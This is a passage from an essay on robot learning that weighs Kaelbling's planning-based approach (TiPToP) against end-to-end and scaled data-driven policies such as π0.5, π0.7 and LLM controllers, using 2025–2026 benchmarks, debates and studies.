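TiPToP's lead has shrunk. In May 2026, a post on the TiPToP documentation site described its 46.1 per cent as nearly double the next-best score without special training. By July, WALL-OSS-0.5 had almost caught up. TiPToP has probably also lost its overall first place on the "next to" task. *Atomic Policy* (2026) reports 43.5 per cent for a MolmoBot model with further training, and 48.5 per cent when a planning and checking loop also guided the same model step by step. That comparison comes closer than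 TiPToP's to isolating the value of planning, because both versions use the same underlying network. However, the gain is ten more successes in 200 attempts, in only 20 different scenes. Scores from different months are also hard to compare, because the benchmark's scenes have become harder since its release, according to *OmniAct* (2026).

Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), from Ai2 and the University of Washington, later tested TiPToP in heavier clutter. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, robots had to pick out an object surrounded by others in 1,000 simulated scenes. The best end-to-end policy succeeded 18 per cent of the time and TiPToP nearly twice as often, although it too got much worse as clutter increased. The end-to-end policies tended to fail in the same scenes despite their different designs. All had trained on DROID demonstrations, and in a sample of these only about one in six had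 four or more objects close to the target. Guru and colleagues therefore suspect the data more than the architecture. TiPToP's better score doesn't show which is responsible, because TiPToP differs from the end-to-end policies in both data and architecture.

Guru and colleagues also tested memory. A ball lies under one of two raised mugs, the mugs drop, and the robot has to lift the one that hides the ball. No end-to-end policy succeeded more than 0.3 per cent of the time, and they note that none of the openly released policies that could run in their test has a memory. They then built a modular system in which a Gemini model remembers which mug hides the ball and a separate policy grasps it. It succeeded in 28 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent when the same policy grasped a mug at random. This supports Kaelbling's view that a robot needs to keep track of what it can't currently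 see, but a network with memory might learn to do so without a separate module.

### What "no robot training data" means

Shen and colleagues collected no demonstrations for TiPToP, and moving it to a different type of arm took them two to three hours. In MIT's *Robots That Think Before They Act*, Kaelbling calls it "a great demonstration" of how efficient and general planning can be. But TiPToP depends on Gemini and other large pretrained networks, which are products of scaling (improving systems by adding data, computation and model size). The comparison with π0.5-DROID is therefore between two ways of using large-scale learning. Both systems use it to perceive the scene and interpret the instruction, but π0.5-DROID also uses it to choose actions, which TiPToP leaves to a planner.

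TiPToP is better at working out what to do and in what order, while π0.5-DROID is better at recovering when something slips. Shen and colleagues propose using learned policies as skills inside the planner, especially for jobs such as folding cloth or handling cables. A person or a learning algorithm would have to specify when each skill can be used and what it achieves. A simpler option would be for the two to take turns. For example, a learned policy could open a drawer, TiPToP could pack it, and the policy could close it.

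### General models as robot controllers

In the autumn of 2026, several groups reported good results from a third approach, in which a general vision-language model controls the robot without training on robot demonstrations. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten simulated tasks, including stacking blocks in order and turning mugs upright. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, compared with 18 for π0.5. A hybrid of the two succeeded in 46, so adding the specialised robot policy did not help. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that an AI agent scored 99.0 per cent on a set of simulated manipulation tasks, while programs written by human experts averaged 82.6 per cent.

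These models are weaker at delicate physical work. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) places Claude Opus 5.5 third and Astra fourth on a leaderboard of robot policies. Opus scored 0.97 out of 1 for following instructions but only 0.47 for general manipulation, where the top-ranked policy scored 0.66. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, found a similar pattern on a real arm. An untrained model picked up a cucumber in 93 per cent of attempts. π0.5 succeeded in 70 per cent after ten demonstrations of the task and 100 per cent after thirty. The untrained model generally failed at harder jobs, such as hanging a cup on a peg.

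Speed is another problem. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models what a robot should do next and whether its last action had worked. Astra answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly but took almost nine seconds over each, which would be too slow for riding a unicycle, Kaelbling's example. A small model took about a quarter of a second and got 52 per cent right.

The results support Kaelbling's view that a robot should reason at run-time, but they pose a problem for part of her argument, because engineers did not design Astra's reasoning and it worked without a hand-written model of picking and placing. Some designed structure remains in the software around the model. In MotorMind, Li and colleagues used the same general model in separate roles, including planning subgoals, proposing short movements, watching for mistakes and checking results, while a conventional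 controller moved the arm. With the fast model, this system succeeded in 67 per cent of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks, against 13 per cent for the best earlier method they tested that also had no training on those tasks. With the more capable GPT-6 Sol in the same design, success rose to 83 per cent.

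## Where does she stand in the debate about scaling?

Astra's ability to reason came from training on a huge scale, and many researchers expect the same approach to produce the other abilities a general-purpose robot needs. Kaelbling doubts that data alone will be enough.

### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but progress then stalled and general methods that could use far more computation overtook these programs. For example, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who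 had tried to capture how people understand the game.

Sutton warns against building in some of the things Kaelbling wants to build in. He argues that because the world is endlessly complex, researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and should build in only the methods that can discover such things. Kaelbling's 2020 list of things to build in included abstraction over objects and the fact that a robot is a jointed body in space. The two agree about convolution, one of the few built-in assumptions that Sutton says modern vision networks still use.

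Kaelbling and Sutton are also closer on planning than one might expect. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a planner is a search program. His objection applies to the hand-written models that a planner uses to predict the results of actions. In chess, the rules specify exactly what each move does. No such rules cover a robot pushing a full cup, so engineers have to write that model or the robot has to learn it. Kaelbling's experience with the hand-programmed 2013 robot partly fits Sutton's pattern, because she gave up the hand-written models but kept the architecture.

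Sutton's argument rests on computation getting cheaper, which does not by itself give robots more experience of the physical world. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, quantifies the problem in the abstract of his NYU talk *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* by converting the words and images used to train large vision-language models into time, which comes to about 100,000 years.

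Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, thinks robot developers can close the gap. He told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that real-world data is "not actually that costly". Collecting it takes money, organisation and work that researchers dislike, but he considers it no harder than building a bridge. Once robots are useful enough to deploy, they can collect data while they work. Levine asks listeners to imagine a million robots. Working continuously, they would record 100,000 years of experience in just over five weeks. Much of it would be repetitive, and Levine accepts that some tasks teach a model little after the first few hours. He also rejects the idea that developers only need to add more data to today's technology. He expects each increase in data to raise new research problems, which developers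 must solve before the next increase is worthwhile.

His early evidence came from an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained one model on recordings from 33 other robotics laboratories, then sent it to some of those laboratories to try. By his account, it succeeded on average 50 per cent more often than the systems those laboratories had tuned for their own robots and tasks. His company's current approach also challenges an item on Kaelbling's list, because its engineers do not build in a description of each robot's body. The model identifies the robot from the camera images. It outputs about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot the company has controlled, and simpler robots ignore the spare ones.

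Russ Tedrake, Kaelbling's colleague at MIT, reports that scale can also replace hand-written recovery routines. His team trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As the demonstrations grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers had previously written by hand, according to *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, an account from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. TiPToP lacks this ability, so the result is a serious point against leaving everything to a planner. The account gives no figures for how much data the robot needed or how often it recovered.

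### The debate in Atlanta

Tedrake described this work in May 2025 at ICRA, a major robotics conference, in a debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Daniela Rus of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech joined him in arguing that it will. Kaelbling, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that it will not. Goldberg moderated the debate.

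The opening speeches are a poor guide to what the speakers believe. Grassmann (2025) explains in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that each speaker had three minutes to defend an assigned side, then moved towards a personal view during questions and closing remarks. In his judgement, all six respect hybrid approaches. An audience question about synthetic training data shows how much the two sides overlap, because such data usually comes from a simulator, which is a model that somebody had to build.

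According to Grassmann, Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of priors, meaning built-in assumptions, and data, and saw the question as how much of one can replace the other. She has argued much the same since the 1990s, so this is probably more than a debating position. She also objected to comparisons with language models, because language is not robotics and robotics is "going to be way harder". Levine agrees that robots pose fundamental problems that language models do not face, but he and Kaelbling disagree about whether the extra difficulty calls for more built-in structure.

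MIT CSAIL also attributes to Kaelbling the remark that data can show patterns but models give understanding. Grassmann credits Billard with a very similar line, so the remark is weak evidence of Kaelbling's own view. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarised the debate for *Science Robotics*, but Kaelbling did not co-write it.

### Rationality at design-time and at run-time

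In November 2024, Kaelbling gave a talk called "The Role of Rationality in Modern AI" in the University of Maryland's *AIM Distinguished Lecture Series*. In her abstract, she describes the classical approach, in which a system reasons with explicit beliefs, goals and plans to choose its actions. She concedes that the success of neural networks is evidence that this approach "may no longer have a role to play in AI". She proposed to ask whether rationality belongs at design-time, at run-time or both.

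Engineers are rational at design-time when they choose the program that should perform best in the worlds it will face, whether or not that program reasons. In the earlier assembly-line example, a fixed script was the best choice because the engineers had done all the thinking in advance. A robot is rational at run-time when it uses its beliefs and goals to work out what to do. The success of end-to-end networks therefore casts doubt only on the need for run-time rationality. An advocate of scaling could accept Kaelbling's whole formula for expected performance and still conclude that the best program is one enormous policy.

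By January 2025 she had changed her account of the field. The abstract for a lecture in Singapore, in NUS's *The Role of Rationality in Modern AI*, says that end-to-end learning had begun to look like a plausible route to general-purpose agents, but that researchers were now seeing the limits of "pure behavior learning" and bringing back search and explicit reasoning. She used almost the same words about robots at Carnegie Mellon in April 2026. For a lecture in Darmstadt that October, titled "Rational Robots", she promised to argue outright for the approach. The abstract, in Rhine-Main Universities' *CS Distinguished Lecture Series*, describes robots that hold explicit beliefs about the three-dimensional world, receive goals from people and reason about how to achieve them.

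Her confidence seems to have grown, but her research aim has barely changed. Even in the Maryland abstract, she promised work on how learning can help systems that reason at run-time. She also names no experiment in the abstracts where pure behaviour learning reached its limit. When Sciascia asked her what would be signs of failure, she offered a test.

### Does each new ability need less data?

Kaelbling's test, mentioned earlier, is whether the data needed for each new ability falls. Suppose two robots each learn ten household jobs to the same standard. Robot A needs 100 hours of demonstrations for every job. Robot B also needs 100 hours for its first job, but each later job takes 30 per cent less than the one before:

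| | 1st job | 2nd job | 5th job | 10th job | All ten jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Robot B | 100 hours | 70 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours | 324 hours |

Robot B is reusing what it has learned, provided the later jobs are not simply easier, as folding a towel is after folding a shirt. The test does not measure whether a robot is worth buying. A robot that needed one hour of data for every new job would fail the test but still be easy to teach.

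To compare fairly with planning robots, the test should count engineers' time as well as data. If every new skill takes TiPToP's designers about as long as whiteboard wiping did, TiPToP fails the test when it is measured in days of work, even though its planner can combine each new skill with the old ones.

Some of the best evidence that end-to-end systems can pass comes from Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, which describes a newer Physical Intelligence model. In one experiment, they asked the model to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. It had learned to fold laundry from recordings of much smaller robots and had no laundry data from these arms. It changed its grip to suit the larger arms and succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten expert human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6 per cent. The model therefore needed no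 extra data to match the operators' first attempts with this robot and task.

Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90 per cent on familiar tasks but fall to between 60 and 80 per cent on new ones. To apply Kaelbling's test properly, they would also have to measure how much data it takes to close that gap and whether that amount falls from one task to the next.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a harder example, cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. When told only to load the potato, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used several of these coaching sessions to train a second policy to give the instructions, and with that policy the robot did about as well as with a human coach. The new ability still needed data, but speaking instructions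 is much easier than steering a robot's arms through the whole task.

It is hard to say how new the task was, because after a long search the company found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related recordings from the public DROID dataset. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may be remixing skills it learned elsewhere, and argue that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation. Kaelbling largely agrees. She told Sciascia that a robot has generalised effectively if it can assemble a solution from parts it has already learned. But when examples in the training data go unnoticed, a new ability seems to have needed less data than it did.

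The variety of robot data seems to matter more than its volume. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20 per cent of their data, the model became much worse at short tasks it had not been trained on. Removing a random 20 per cent did far less harm. In a separate laundry experiment, adding lower-quality demonstrations could make the model worse unless each demonstration was labelled for speed and quality. With the labels, the model kept improving as the data grew. This supports Levine's view that more data and new methods have to advance together. It also partly supports Kaelbling, because the engineers' decision about what to label determined whether more data helped.

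Other results suggest that adding new abilities takes some effort, but not much. Levine told Heater about a list of tasks that a former colleague had expected to be hard for robots, including washing a frying pan. Levine's company managed almost all of them with "a little bit of specialized data" and no new research. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to customers, who can upload their own data and train the models further. We can't tell from this whether the tenth ability takes less effort to add than the first. I expect it does, based on the π0.7 results, though the company ran those experiments on its own model.

 

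### Can a robot learn to reason?

π0.7 is not one undivided network. A high-level policy chooses the next step and states it in words, such as "open the fridge door". A second network draws a picture of what the cameras should see after that step. The main network then turns the words and the picture into movements. Engineers chose this division and the networks learned the rest, which is close to what Kaelbling recommends. Splitting a task into stages is even on her list of things to build in.

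Ai and colleagues call the network that draws the pictures a world model, but it shows a desirable near future, whereas the model in Kaelbling's planners predicts what a particular action would do, so that the planner can compare alternatives. The pictures were still critical to success when the researchers asked for food to be moved from the microwave to the fridge, although all the relevant training data showed robots doing the reverse.

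Levine told Heater about a similar kind of reasoning. A robot told to clean the kitchen writes down that it should put a plate in the dishwasher, then acts. If it chooses the wrong step, a person can correct the written thought without steering the arms. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine said that good decisions always require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. He does not mind whether a robot makes this comparison with a learned simulator or a learned estimate of how good each option is, but the choice matters to Kaelbling because she thinks a world model copes better with unusual cases than a stored policy.

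Robots that reason in words support her claim that long tasks need reasoning at run-time. They also show that a robot can learn much of that reasoning from data. Her position allows for this, since she told Sciascia that today's reasoning methods often use models that come from data or large language models. The results are harder to reconcile with the view that engineers must specify the objects, relations and effects that a robot reasons about.

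One of Levine's examples shows why both approaches still struggle. His company's robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away. A planner that kept track of which plates were clean could have sent the plate back to the sink, but only if its model included the fact that floors make plates dirty. Engineers cannot list every such fact. Levine hopes progress with language models will help supply this common sense, which he now considers a harder problem than basic movement.

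### Would explicit beliefs make robots safer?

In her Maryland abstract, Kaelbling named safety as one possible benefit of reasoning at run-time. The later versions refer to understandability instead. When Sciascia asked whether explicit beliefs and goals are the key to safer robots, she said she did not know whether they were "the key", but they could certainly help. People can follow what such a robot is doing internally and check what individual parts of its model mean. A robot that represents its uncertainty can also act cautiously or gather more information. If it assigns a 70 per cent probability to a bottle containing water and the rest to bleach, it can read the label before filling the kettle.

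However, these beliefs increasingly come from learned perception, which is as opaque as any other large network. If a vision network assigns a 99 per cent probability to the bleach being water, the robot's belief is easy to read but wrong. A planner that engineers have verified will then produce a plan to boil the bleach that is valid given that belief. Explicit goals have the same weakness, as when Gemini misread an instruction and gave TiPToP the wrong goal. Even so, a person or a second sensor can check an explicit belief before the robot acts on it.

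People can also check the next step that a robot writes down, but its movements may not follow the words. Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a certain scene during training, the model often learns to ignore the instruction and repeat the habit. They tested this by telling robots to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin. π0.7 followed these instructions much more often than the company's earlier models, though nothing in its design guarantees that it will. A planner, by design, accepts only plans that reach the stated goal according to its model. This is an advantage of Kaelbling's approach, as long as the model and the beliefs are accurate.
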